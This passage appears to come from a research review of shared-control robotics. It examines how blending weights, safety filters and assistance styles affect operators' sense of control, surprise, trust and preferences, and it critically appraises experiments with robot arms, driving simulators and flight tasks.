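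The results also call for caution because most participants were young adults who spent between 20 minutes and two hours on a simple task with nothing at stake. Someone who uses an assistive arm every day would know its behaviour far better. They might become quicker to spot an unusual correction, or they might learn to expect the assisted motion, so that the robot's help no longer stands out. Ueda and colleagues leave open whether using an automated tool changes a person's internal model of it in this way.

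In other tasks, people sometimes notice when automation increases. They felt less control as it increased in a flight simulator that Berberian and colleagues tested in 2012, and on the robot arm that Collier and colleagues used.

People can also feel in control without holding a false belief about how much control they have. A person who gives a high rating at 90% automation may only mean that the cursor went where they wanted, and might still answer correctly if asked how much the stick contributed to its movement. None of these experiments used a more direct test, which would be to ask operators where the gripper would go if they suddenly turned the stick by 30° and compare their answers with the controller's actual response.

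## When do people notice the robot's share?

People tend to notice the robot's share when it turns the motion away from what they commanded or takes over a step they would otherwise do themselves. In most experiments with these features, people felt less in control as the machine did more, but in the first dot experiment and at low levels of automation in the cursor task, they felt more in control.

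People can feel less in control without noticing the robot's share. Someone whose gripper responds weakly may blame a worn motor. Most of the experiments below asked only about the feeling of control, but one also asked people how much the robot was helping.

### Telling two weights apart

Collier and colleagues tested whether 24 people could notice differences in the robot's share of control. They explained the arbitration weight as the fraction of the output command that comes from the robot, showed a diagram, and let participants practise with the dial that set it. Then they removed the dial and hid the weight. In each of five rounds, participants steered the gripper to a small can twice, with either the same weight or different weights for the two reaches, and said which reach had more assistance or whether the two were the same.

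The two weights differed by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. When they differed by 0.1, most participants called them equal. At every other difference, more participants answered correctly than not. On average, they got three of the five rounds right, while guessing among the three possible answers would give about 1.7. The threshold for noticing a difference, between 0.1 and 0.2, is a rough estimate because each of the 24 participants judged each difference only once.

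People can see a change in the robot's weight only if their command differs from the robot's. Suppose the operator steers 30° away from the robot's course. On an arm like this one, which blends only direction, raising the robot's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 turns the motion another 6° toward the robot's course. If both steer straight at the can, the same change has no effect. The threshold therefore depends on how people steered, and could be higher for an operator who takes the same route as the robot.

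The test shows that people can compare two reaches, but not that they know how much control they have. A participant could rank every pair correctly and still believe that a weight of 0.7 was 0.3. The weight also stayed fixed during each reach, and participants knew to look for a difference. If a controller raises its weight from 0.2 to 0.7 mid-movement, the operator has no earlier reach to compare it with and may not be looking for a change.

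Fribourg and colleagues' study of a shared virtual body comes closer to measuring whether people know their absolute share, because participants rated each trial on its own. Their ratings followed their actual weight well, but they used a scale from 1 to 7 rather than estimating a percentage. Ratings also seemed to depend on personality. People who generally believe they control the events in their lives reported less control over the shared body, although an earlier virtual-reality study found the opposite.

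### Control ratings on a real arm

After the second reach in each round, Collier and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". They adapted the statements from a questionnaire used by Fribourg and colleagues. Each participant rated them once at each of the weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. As the robot's weight rose, participants agreed less with the three positive statements and more with the fourth, that the arm did not move as intended.

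Ratings dropped significantly when the weight rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and again from 0.5 to 0.75, but not from 0 to 0.25 or from 0.75 to 1. Geometry may partly explain this. If the two commands are equally fast and at right angles, raising the weight from 0 to 0.25 turns the motion by 18°, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 turns it by another 27°. The five-point scale may also have left little room for differences at either end.

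Participants felt more in control on reaches where the gripper took a longer path, with a correlation of 0.52. Collier and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between agency and efficiency. But giving the robot more weight both straightened the path and lowered the ratings, so the correlation doesn't show that a more efficient reach makes people feel less in control at a given weight. On some reaches with a high robot weight, the path was nearly direct and participants' average rating was still above neutral.

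The disagreement angle tended to be larger on reaches with low ratings, which supports it as a possible indicator. But for a given pair of commands, a higher weight also increases the angle, so the result doesn't show that the angle adds anything to knowing the weight.

In the last part of the study, participants got the dial back and could change the weight before or during each trial. Each participant did eight recorded trials, trying to grasp a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average weight was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, and the weight stayed constant throughout two thirds of all trials.

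The dial also started at 0.5 every time. A participant who wanted equal control would have left it there, but so would one who had no preference or was too busy steering. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the result, and suspect that using the dial took too much mental effort. Starting the dial at a random value would help separate preference from inaction. If people stayed near their starting value whether it was 0.2 or 0.8, the average setting would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

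The trials at the two ends of the dial are more informative, because participants had to turn it to get there. The average weight was around 1 in 20.3% of trials (about 39) and around 0 in 4.7% (about 9). Some people evidently chose a setting at which they would feel little control, although the stick still controlled the arm's speed at 1. Five people who chose 1 almost every time could account for all 39 of those trials.

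### Taking over whole steps

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) describes a flight simulator experiment in which participants did not have to infer the machine's share from the motion. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise watched an aircraft follow a planned route. When another aircraft appeared in the way, the participant or the machine had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out.

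At the lowest of four levels of automation, the participant chose the heading, used the scroll wheel and pressed the button. At each higher level, the computer took over one more of these tasks, in that order, until the participant only watched. After each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. Their ratings fell with each increase in automation.

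Participants also estimated the time between the button press and a message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked. At the highest level of automation, where they pressed nothing, a light and a sound marked the start of the interval. The estimates grew longer with each level of automation, a sign of weaker intentional binding, except at the shortest delay (750 ms), where the level made no significant difference. Within each person, longer estimates went with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84.

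At the first three levels, participants pressed the same button at the end, but they felt less responsible for the manoeuvre when the computer had chosen the heading, and even less when the computer had also entered it. Giving final approval therefore didn't make them feel as if they had done the whole task. The experiment doesn't show how well people detect a hidden contribution, because participants knew which steps they had done.

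Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, divided a task in a similar way and got a much less clear result. Thirty people without disabilities worked in pairs, each controlling a mobile robot that fetched food and drink in a simulated kitchen. At the most manual level, they used their gaze to drive the robot and select objects, and chose between two actions by imagining a movement while electrodes recorded their brain activity. At the middle level, they looked at a destination and the robot drove itself there. At the highest level, they chose only a meal and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

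The level of autonomy had a barely significant overall effect on participants' positive sense of agency (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The difference closest to significance was between the middle level and full automation, with higher agency at the middle level (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness didn't change significantly. The paper's introduction describes the most manual level as significantly worse for agency, but the paper's comparisons don't support this (p = 0.92 against the middle level and p = 0.34 against full automation).

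The result may be weak because the manual level gave people more steps to control but poor control over them. Pairs completed the task in only 2 of 15 attempts at that level, compared with 12 at the middle level and 10 under full automation. In offline tests, the software identified the imagined movement correctly only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If doing more of the task raises agency and failing at it lowers it, the two effects could have cancelled out. The experiment can't confirm this, partly because the input devices also changed. People selected objects with brain signals under full automation and with gaze at the other two levels.

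### Helping towards the same target or a different one

The robot in Collier and colleagues' study always headed for the correct can. Takechi, Nakamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Sense of Agency, Sense of Body Ownership*, varied both the robot's share of control and its target. Twenty people wore a tracker on one hand and used a robot arm to pick up a ball and move it. The arm followed a blend of the hand's motion and the robot's own. In some conditions, the robot aimed for the same ball as the participant, and in others for the one next to it.

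When the person and the robot had the same target, giving the robot half the weight didn't significantly lower people's ratings of their control compared with controlling the arm alone, but giving it three quarters or all of the weight did. When their targets differed, ratings were significantly lower even with the robot at half the weight. In those trials, the arm picked up the robot's ball every time the robot had at least half the weight. When the robot had a quarter of the weight, ratings didn't differ significantly between same-target and different-target trials.

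The median rating was slightly higher when the robot had a quarter of the weight than when it had none. Takechi and colleagues take this to mean that a little assistance made people feel more in control, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that people tolerate a larger robot share, up to a limit, when the robot's goal matches theirs.

Helpful and unhelpful forces on the hand produced a similar but weaker pattern. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) had 22 people move a motorised handle to one of three targets. Shortly after each movement began, the handle pushed their hand towards the correct target, towards a wrong one, or not at all. The push lasted 300 ms and peaked at 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. A cursor on the screen copied the hand's movement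 after a delay.

On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their sense of agency at an average of 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with a correct push and 0.56 with a wrong one. Only the difference between no push and a wrong push was significant. According to the abstract, participants felt stronger agency when the machine helped them correctly, even though they contributed less. This compares a correct push with a wrong one, and that difference was not significant. Collier and colleagues list the experiment among those in which automation improved agency, but the average rating was highest with no automation.

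Endo and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the cursor's delay. The participants underestimated it by 78 ms after a correct push, 56 ms after no push and 47 ms after a wrong one. The kind of push had no significant overall effect on the estimates, although this order would fit the idea that correct help increases agency.

The experiment changed the direction of the robot's contribution much more than people's share of the work. Endo and colleagues calculated the person's share of the force that moved the handle, after subtracting forces that cancelled each other. This share was 77.4% when the robot pushed in the correct direction and 80.3% when it pushed in the wrong one, so the results are mainly about being pushed the wrong way.

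### Why did assistance sometimes increase the feeling of control?

The experiments in which assistance raised agency differ from the others in several ways at once. The table compares each rating with the rating given under the least assistance in the same experiment.

| Experiment | What the machine did | What the person did | Agency ratings with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dot task, Wen and colleagues | Ignored key presses that would turn the dot away from the goal | Pressed keys throughout | Higher when the response was slow |
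| Cursor task, Ueda and colleagues | Moved the cursor closer to the correct position | Steered continuously | Higher at α = 0.33, lower from 0.95 |
| Robot arm, Collier and colleagues | Turned the motion towards the target | Steered continuously | Lower from α = 0.5 |
| Robot arm with a shared target, Takechi and colleagues | Pulled the arm towards the ball | Moved a hand continuously | Lower from α = 0.75 |
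| Handle with a correct push, Endo and colleagues | Pushed the hand towards the target | Made one short reach | No significant difference |
| Flight simulator, Berberian and colleagues | Took over separate steps | Gave single commands | Lower at every level |
| Kitchen robots, Douglas and colleagues | Took over driving, then most choices | Mostly gave single commands | No significant difference between levels |

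Knowing that help exists isn't enough to reverse the increase in people's sense of agency. Inoue and colleagues told people about the help in a dot task, and it still raised their sense of agency. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't explain why the dot and cursor tasks with hidden help had different results from the study by Collier and colleagues, who explained their controller in detail. Looking for the help may be enough to reverse the effect, since the increase disappeared when Wen and colleagues asked participants to watch for missing key presses.

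Beliefs about who acted can also matter by themselves. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which people caused a tone but wrongly believed that someone else had. They showed less intentional binding than when they knew they had caused it. Collier and colleagues' participants knew about the robot and had to judge its contribution. No comparison group used the arm without the explanation, so we don't know how much knowing about the robot and judging its contribution lowered their ratings.

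Takechi and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters if the help redirects people to another goal, and found that it does. But redirection can't explain why people felt less agency with Collier and colleagues' robot arm, because the person and the robot had the same goal. Their paths to it may still have differed. The robot always steered in a straight line, while the participant had to push the joystick for horizontal movement and twist it to go up or down. Someone who did one and then the other would have felt the robot change the arm's course, even though it was steering toward the right place.

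An experiment with a construction machine gives some support for this idea. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, operators felt about as much control as in manual operation when the system blended an ideal path with their own. Their sense of agency was much weaker when the system steered towards the goal. The review attributes this to the poor feedback that helping with the goal gave operators about their immediate movements. In the dot task, the computer only removed commands, so the dot never turned in a direction the person hadn't asked for. With the robot's weight at 1, the gripper on Collier and colleagues' arm headed for the can whichever way the person pushed the stick. This difference probably matters, but none of these experiments isolated it.

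Ueda and colleagues suggest that people keep their sense of agency more easily when they operate a machine continuously. The flight simulator results fit this, but the results from the two robot arms don't, since people moved both arms continuously and still felt less in control when the robot's share of control was high. None of these studies compared continuous and step-by-step versions of the same task, which would test the idea directly.

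Better evidence links people's sense of agency to how easily they can perceive the machine's contribution. The driving review describes a simulator that corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers still felt less agency than when driving manually. According to the review, this was probably because they could easily detect the corrections. Davis and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they also asked people using the artificial hand how much assistance they had received. The hand's automatic reflex always closed the gripper by the same amount, but people generally perceived less assistance the later it came, with the lowest average rating at a delay of 500 ms. Agency ratings showed roughly the reverse pattern. Timing also changed how much the reflex helped, so the difference people perceived was at least partly real.

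Slowing a motion may be less noticeable than redirecting it. In the cursor experiment *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* (2026), agency ratings rose sharply with each increase in the person's share of control, while changes in speed had little effect overall. When people had full control, cutting the cursor's speed to a quarter lowered their ratings, but halving it made no significant difference. A safety filter that only slows a gripper might therefore go unnoticed for longer than a blend that redirects it, although the experiment involved no robot or safety filter.

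Assistance can also raise agency more when people are struggling without it. In the first dot task, help raised agency only when the dot responded slowly. People who already feel firmly in control, like those using the artificial hand, have less to gain. The same might be true of people using Collier and colleagues' arm, who had practised steering it before the test. In Endo and colleagues' experiment, the correct push didn't make the reach faster, so people had no improvement to take credit for.

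Some of the disagreement may come from how the questions were worded. Berberian and colleagues asked people how strongly they had caused a manoeuvre, and someone who had only watched could answer accurately without relying on any feeling. People asked whether a cursor was under control can more easily say yes because it went where it should. But wording can't explain all of the disagreement, because Collier and colleagues also asked whether the arm "moved just like I wanted to", and agreement with that fell too.

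The driving review adds that people who notice that experimental conditions differ tend to rate them differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. It also describes people who learned a new motor skill alone or with a partner. Their sense of agency rose sharply when they switched from working with a partner to working alone, but didn't change when they switched the other way, so their earlier experience affected how they judged their control. Collier and colleagues asked for control ratings after each pair of reaches, when participants also had to decide which reach had more assistance. Some of the fall in those ratings may therefore reflect what participants had concluded about the robot's share, not only how much control they felt while steering.

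## Which interventions surprise operators?

Operators complain most about interventions that override them suddenly, resist their corrections or steer the robot toward the wrong goal. A slowdown with no visible cause may be just as confusing, but researchers have hardly studied it.

Researchers have run experiments on how people respond to abrupt takeovers, to a steering wheel that pushes back, and to a robot that keeps switching between wrong goals. The evidence on joystick-controlled robots that resist correction, and on unexplained slowness, comes mainly from users' comments and researchers' interpretations. In the experiments, researchers seldom asked participants whether they were surprised. Most asked how frustrated or how much in control participants felt, but frustration doesn't show surprise, because people can be frustrated by something they expected.

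### Two safety filters on a racetrack

The racing experiment by Oh and colleagues comes closest to testing whether abrupt takeovers surprise people. Using a steering wheel and pedals, 83 volunteers drove the Silverstone circuit in the game Assetto Corsa, with one slower car to overtake. A smooth filter assisted 29 of them, a last-resort filter assisted another 29, and the remaining 25 had no filter. The groups had similar driving experience. Both filters used the same learned estimate of danger, so the filters differed only in how they intervened.

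Everyone first drove for five minutes, knowing they had no assistance. In the second session, each person drove for ten minutes with their group's filter or with none. The researchers told all three groups that they might receive AI assistance. In the third session, everyone drove for another five minutes without a filter.

After each session, participants rated pairs of opposing statements from 1 to 5. The pair about control was "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" and "There were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted". The researchers reversed the score for the second statement and averaged the two. Other pairs covered confidence, smoothness and satisfaction. After the second session, participants also rated whether the assistant's actions were predictable and whether those actions "surprised me at times", whether they trusted it to keep them safe, and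 whether they felt uneasy that it might cause an accident. In two more pairs, they rated whether its actions made sense and whether it seemed competent.

| Second session | Smooth filter | Last-resort filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Average input modification | 0.184 | 0.305 | 0 |
| Feeling of control | Significantly higher than with the last-resort filter | Lowest, and down from the first session | Highest, but not significantly above the smooth filter |
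| Satisfaction | Significantly higher than in both other groups | Lower | Lower |

The smooth filter changed the driver's commands for about three of the ten minutes, and the last-resort filter for about two. Drivers still felt more in control with the smooth filter, which made smaller changes. The averages in the table appear to include the time when the filters did nothing. If so, the smooth filter changed the command by about 0.61 on average while active, and the last-resort filter by about 1.55. Completely reversing the steering, throttle and brake would be a change of 3.46.

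Better protection from crashes probably doesn't explain the difference in ratings, because failures didn't differ significantly between the two filters. Drivers with the smooth filter did have significantly fewer failures than those without a filter. The cause could be the size of the changes, their suddenness, or the last-resort filter ignoring what the driver is doing while it acts. The experiment varied all three together.

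Oh and colleagues also tested the smooth filter with a computer driver at ten settings and confirmed that intervening earlier makes the motion smoother but changes the commands more. They chose an intermediate setting, partly by trying it themselves.

### What the drivers were rating

Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter doesn't compromise the driver's agency compared with having no filter. The data don't establish this, because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. With groups of 29 and 25, a simple comparison would have less than an even chance of detecting a true drop of half a standard deviation. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable drop in advance, then rule out a larger one. The ratings do show that drivers felt more in control with the smooth filter than with the last-resort one.

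Whenever either filter intervened, arrows on the screen showed which way it was changing the steering and whether it was adding or removing braking, with longer arrows for larger changes. The smooth filter intervened more often and so displayed arrows more often, but its drivers still felt more in control, though they may have been too busy to look at the arrows. The arrows could also have widened this difference in perceived control, since the last-resort filter's larger changes produced longer arrows. No group drove without the arrows, so we can't tell how people would rate a smooth filter whose interventions were hidden.

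The comparisons with the unassisted group are also odd, because these drivers rated an assistant that didn't exist. Including them was sensible, since people who believe they may be getting help can feel better about their driving even when they get none, but it changes what the ratings mean. Drivers rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than the unassisted group rated its nonexistent assistant, but an assistant that never does anything is easy to predict. Drivers also trusted the smooth filter significantly more than the unassisted group trusted its nonexistent assistant. Trust in the last-resort filter fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either.

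The two statements in the predictability score were also poorly matched. The researchers used Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is a common minimum, to check whether the statements in each pair measured the same thing. The control statements scored 0.716, but the predictability statements scored only 0.175, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 if answers to the two statements were equally spread out. People who called the assistant predictable were therefore barely less likely to say that it had surprised them.

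That is plausible, because a driver may learn that the filter always brakes before a hairpin bend and still be startled each time by how late and how hard it brakes. It also means that the average of the two answers is a poor measure of surprise, and the results don't give the answers to the surprise statement separately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that abrupt takeovers reduce the feeling of control, but only weak evidence that they surprise people more.

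### After the filter was gone

The third session tested whether drivers had come to rely on the filter. The unassisted group's average lap time improved with each session. Both filter groups were fastest in the second session, when the smooth filter's group was the only one to average under three minutes. Both groups slowed down in the third session and were slightly slower than the unassisted group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

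Oh and colleagues read this as a tendency towards over-reliance. But the slower laps could also reflect less practice at driving alone, since the unassisted group had driven alone for fifteen minutes before the last session and the others for only five. The measure is also noisy. Each driver's score was their final lap time, and at this speed a five-minute session leaves room for only about one complete lap. A single crash could distort that time, because the game put the car back on the track at a standstill.

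### Other sudden takeovers

People sometimes resist a sudden automatic takeover, which can defeat its purpose. *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior* cites several driving studies in which automatic evasive steering often failed to prevent a collision because the driver steered against it.

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, saw milder conflicts with a pair of robot arms. Participants guided the arms by moving two handles. When assistance began, the software took over one arm completely and left the other to the participant. A message appeared on the screen, and the handle for the assisted arm began to move by itself. Participants concentrating on the camera image overlooked the messages, which led to what the researchers call minor control conflicts. The researchers didn't count these conflicts or ask participants about surprise.

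For one group, assistance started when the software classified the person as frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for a full second, based on their face, heart signals and arm movements. Participants had little chance of predicting when it would start. With seven emotional states to classify, the software's output matched the participants' own labels only 26% of the time.

Yet this group rated its overall control at 7.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for a group that worked without help and 6.5 for a group whose assistance depended on the geometry of the task. With ten people in each group and no significance tests, these figures prove little, but they are a reason not to assume that every complete takeover makes people feel less in control. Here the person kept control of one arm throughout and could feel through the handle that the other arm was moving by itself.

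### When the robot resists a correction

A controller that always leaves the operator some control can still surprise them by barely responding to their corrections. Abou Allaban, Dimitrov and Padır (2018), in *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency*, describe this in a wheeled robot with a faulty motion sensor and a weak wireless connection. Fourteen volunteers drove it through a laboratory and a construction area. The controller blended their commands with a route planner's and, according to the paper, gave the planner more weight as the robot approached its goal.

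With α as the robot's weight, the rule they describe would be

α = (1 − d/d₀)(1 − (Δ/Δ₀)²)

where d is the distance to the goal, Δ is the difference between the two commands, and d₀ and Δ₀ are the largest values at which the robot still has any weight. With d₀ at 15 metres, as in the experiment, suppose the operator's command differs from the planner's by half of Δ₀. At 12 metres from the goal, the robot's weight is 0.15, so the operator's correction has 85% of its normal direct effect. At 3 metres, the robot's weight is 0.6 and the correction has only 40% of its effect. The same movement of the controls therefore does much less just when the operator is trying to line the robot up precisely.

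The paper's equation contradicts its description, however. The equation gives this weight to the operator, which would mean more human control near the goal rather than less. The reported behavior fits the description. Near the goal, the robot resisted attempts to correct its heading. Farther away, if a volunteer insisted on another route, the planner recalculated to follow it.

Abou Allaban and colleagues suggest that this resistance frustrated the volunteers, but they didn't measure that effect separately. On a scale from 1 to 10, the volunteers' average rating was 4.43 for frustration, below the midpoint, and 6.64 for feeling in control. They filled in one questionnaire at the end of an experiment that also included manual driving, so the ratings can't be attributed to the assistance. The connection also delayed commands by 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, which could have added to the frustration.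 An earlier part of the project, in which 12 people drove through a doorway with artificial delays and navigation errors, measured only time and distance.

Resistance is easier to measure in a car because it is a force. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook traffic in a driving simulator while an automated system also turned the steering wheel. In one mode, the driver and the system could both apply force at any time. In the other, the system stopped applying force as soon as the driver's force exceeded a low threshold, then gradually took over again once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. Once in every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene.

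The more the driver and the system pushed against each other during a trial, the less the driver agreed that the vehicle had understood their intentions. The vehicle was following a recorded path in both modes, so it could not have understood them. Drivers apparently judged from the force on the wheel whether the car had the same aim as they did. They also said that forces against their intention seemed to take control away from them, and that they had to readjust after abrupt takeovers.

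In an exploratory analysis of the mode with continuous forces, however, drivers reported feeling more in control in trials with more conflict. This may be due to chance, because George and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for their number. Drivers may also have felt more in control because pushing against the wheel and getting their way gave them clear proof of it. The researchers had warned drivers that the system might cause collisions, and it failed in all eight automated trials, so the later failures tested how people handle resistance more than how they react to a surprise.

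An operator using an ordinary joystick can recognise resistance only from the robot's motion. Twelve people compared several robot-arm assistants in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), and participants said the SAPS controller "often resisted their inputs". The likely reason is its agreement rule, which almost cancels small corrections and yields only to large ones. Someone making careful adjustments would find the arm unresponsive and might not guess that a larger movement would work.

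### When the robot keeps changing its mind about the goal

The strongest reactions came from an experiment in which one robot assistant could not identify the right goal. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), 18 people used a joystick to make an arm grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. That assistant's list of goals included only the two front objects. Participants didn't know which assistant they were using, if any.

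This assistant kept switching between the two wrong objects while participants tried to steer past them. One participant, who thought the task was impossible, said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Nobody preferred this assistant. On seven-point scales, participants gave it an average of 5.28 for frustration, compared with 1.61 for steering alone, and 2.06 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.33.

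The software's confidence formula helps explain the loop. It gave a weight of 0.7 to how close the gripper was to an object and 0.3 to how well the person's steering matched a movement towards it. When the gripper was between the two objects, closeness kept the software's confidence high whatever the person did. Steering away from one object could also look like steering towards the other, so an attempt to correct the robot could trigger the next switch. The robot's share of control never exceeded 0.8, which left people just enough control to succeed by steering against it.

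The robot in this test had the wrong goal, changed it repeatedly and resisted correction, so isolating the effect of the switching would require a comparison with a robot that stuck to a single wrong object. People might find that steady error easier to deal with, because they could learn which way to push. Participants were frustrated even though they had met a deliberately mistaken assistant during practice and knew that the robot could be wrong.

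Users in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* similarly complained that CASPER, an assistant that uses a large AI model to predict what the person wants to do, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". It did often infer the wrong task, which slowed them down. Of the 12 users, 11 preferred a system that left the person in full control until its belief in a goal exceeded 0.8, and then gave the robot a weight of only 0.1. With so little weight, a robot can hardly surprise anyone badly, even when it is wrong. But this system also predicted goals more accurately, so the low weight may not be why users preferred it.

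### Obstacles, collisions and the arm's joints

The choice of safety layer can also affect how people experience the same assistance. Guler and colleagues run a solver called BarrierIK after the blend. It enforces safety constraints within the arm's inverse kinematics, the calculation that turns a desired hand position into joint angles, so it protects the elbow and forearm as well as the hand.

They compared it with a solver that ignored obstacles and one that penalized closeness to obstacles but could still move closer to follow the command more accurately. The ten participants used each of the three solvers with and without the robot's help in reaching for objects, making six conditions. They moved three cubes through a cluttered space into a basket in virtual reality, five times per condition. An attempt failed if it took more than three minutes or involved more than five collisions.

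When participants ranked the conditions, some preferred no help and no obstacle avoidance, while the others preferred the robot's help combined with BarrierIK. These two conditions also had the best average scores on combined ratings of workload, control, assistance and safety. Help combined with either of the other solvers did worse.

Guler and colleagues suggest that people like an arm that does only what they command, which makes it predictable, or one whose help is consistent and accounts for obstacles. They say the help in the less popular conditions departed from what people wanted. Collisions probably explain part of the difference, because adding help to either of the other two solvers tended to increase them. The amount of help can't explain it, because all three assisted conditions used the same blending method.

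But collisions can't fully explain these preferences. BarrierIK without the robot's help had the fewest collisions, yet neither group liked it best. *Robot Trajectron V2* reports a similar mismatch in a simulated navigation task, where one assisted controller collided about as often as direct control but participants felt much less safe with it. How a controller behaves between collisions evidently matters too, probably because of unwanted movements.

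With only ten participants, none of the differences in ratings between pairs of BarrierIK conditions was statistically significant, and the researchers call the pattern indicative. They didn't ask participants whether anything the arm did surprised them.

### Slowness with no visible cause

A solver like BarrierIK could produce a particularly puzzling slowdown. Suppose the gripper is moving through empty space towards the mug, but the elbow is about to hit a shelf. The seven-jointed arm can sometimes swing its elbow aside and keep the gripper on course, and the operator may notice nothing. If it can't, the gripper slows or stops with no obstacle near it. An operator watching the gripper has no reason to look at the elbow, and may blame the connection or push the stick harder.

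No one seems to have slowed a robot in this way in a teleoperation experiment and asked the operators what they thought was happening. The nearest measurements are of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no reason. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which an emergency braking system did this to 32 drivers, and 25 of them failed to override it with the accelerator. The researchers had told 16 of the 32 about the system in the way a car manual would, so at least nine of the informed drivers failed. Knowing that a system can intervene evidently doesn't ensure that people can respond when it does.

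A surprising intervention can make people less willing to use the automation. A Tesla driver interviewed in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* says the car braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour in perfect weather, and that they didn't use the system for about a month afterwards.

These drivers knew at once that something had braked the car, but an operator gets no such signal when a smooth filter gradually slows a gripper. The best-documented case of a machine responding weakly without an obvious cue is the ditching of flight 1549.

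## What do arbitration studies show about trust, preference and blame?

People tend to want more help from a robot when the task is hard and the robot has the right goal, and less when it has the wrong one. Otherwise their preferences differ, and some are willing to work more slowly or put in more effort to keep control. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments published between 2012 and 2020, and newer studies largely agree. There is much less evidence on whether people's trust matches what the robot does, or on whom they blame when a shared motion goes wrong.

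### When the robot is right and when it is wrong

In *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a two-page report from 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students try the timid and aggressive blending rules described earlier. Each student used both rules on four tasks, two easy and two hard. The robot had the right goal in one easy task and one hard task, and the wrong goal in the other two.

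A task took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong goal added about 30 seconds, and a hard task added about 23. The students were faster with the timid rule when the robot had the wrong goal. When it had the right goal, they took about the same time with either rule on the easy task, but every student was faster with the aggressive rule on the hard one.

Over all four tasks, the aggressive rule was 19.4 seconds slower on average, but this figure depends on how often the robot was wrong, which was half the time by design. If, for example, aggressive help saved 10 seconds when the robot was right and added 50 when it was wrong, it would be 20 seconds slower on average at that error rate, close to the actual result. With the same savings and delays, it would make no difference on average if the robot were wrong one time in six, and would save time if the robot were wrong less often.

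The students mostly preferred the kind of help that made them faster. All of them preferred aggressive help on the hard task when the goal was right, and they clearly favoured timid help when the goal was wrong. They were split on the easy task with the right goal, where some chose timid help because they felt more in control, even though they were slightly slower with it.

The correlation between preference and time difference was 0.66, so time differences account for a little under half of the variation in preference. This estimate is rough because the 32 data points came from only eight people. On the hard task, a few students strongly preferred aggressive help that had saved them little time, because they liked its precision.

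Dragan and Srinivasa used these results to reconcile two earlier studies, one in which aggressive help did better and one in which people preferred manual control. They argued that the tasks differed in difficulty. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the fact, and the studies differed in other ways too. In their longer 2013 article, they concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

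### Faster but less in control

In 2015, Javdani and colleagues expected people to prefer hindsight optimization, their method of helping before the goal is clear, to ordinary blending. Ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, each once per method. They were significantly faster and steered significantly less with hindsight optimization.

Yet the participants leaned towards blending. They rated how much they would like to use each method on a seven-point scale, giving blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), with 4 as neutral, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant. The second average is about two standard errors below neutral, so people may well have preferred blending, but ten participants were too few to establish this.

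The participants knew they had been faster. One said so but still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

Participants felt more in control with blending, but the methods differed less in ratings of the statement "The robot did what I wanted". Javdani and colleagues suggest that for some people, the robot's movements matched what they wanted even though they weren't in control. If so, these participants could distinguish being in control from getting the movements they wanted, which people in the cursor experiments may not have done.

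The comparison had a weakness, however, because the blending controller gave the robot no weight until the gripper came within a set distance of an object, while hindsight optimization helped from the start. The methods therefore probably also differed in how much they helped. People might have felt just as little in control with a blending controller that started equally early. The early help also made it obvious which method was in use.

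Javdani and colleagues compare two users. One preferred hindsight optimization and let the robot do most of the work, steering only to correct its choice of object. The other preferred blending and sometimes steered against the robot. The researchers calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the second user's goal, and the user's steering would have opposed that too. A better guess about the goal would therefore not have ended the conflict, which was probably about the route. The second user still grasped the object faster with hindsight optimization.

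More practice might have changed some participants' preferences. One participant disliked the method at first but began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. The experiment recorded only three grasps per method, too few to show how common such a change would be.

### Choosing one's own share

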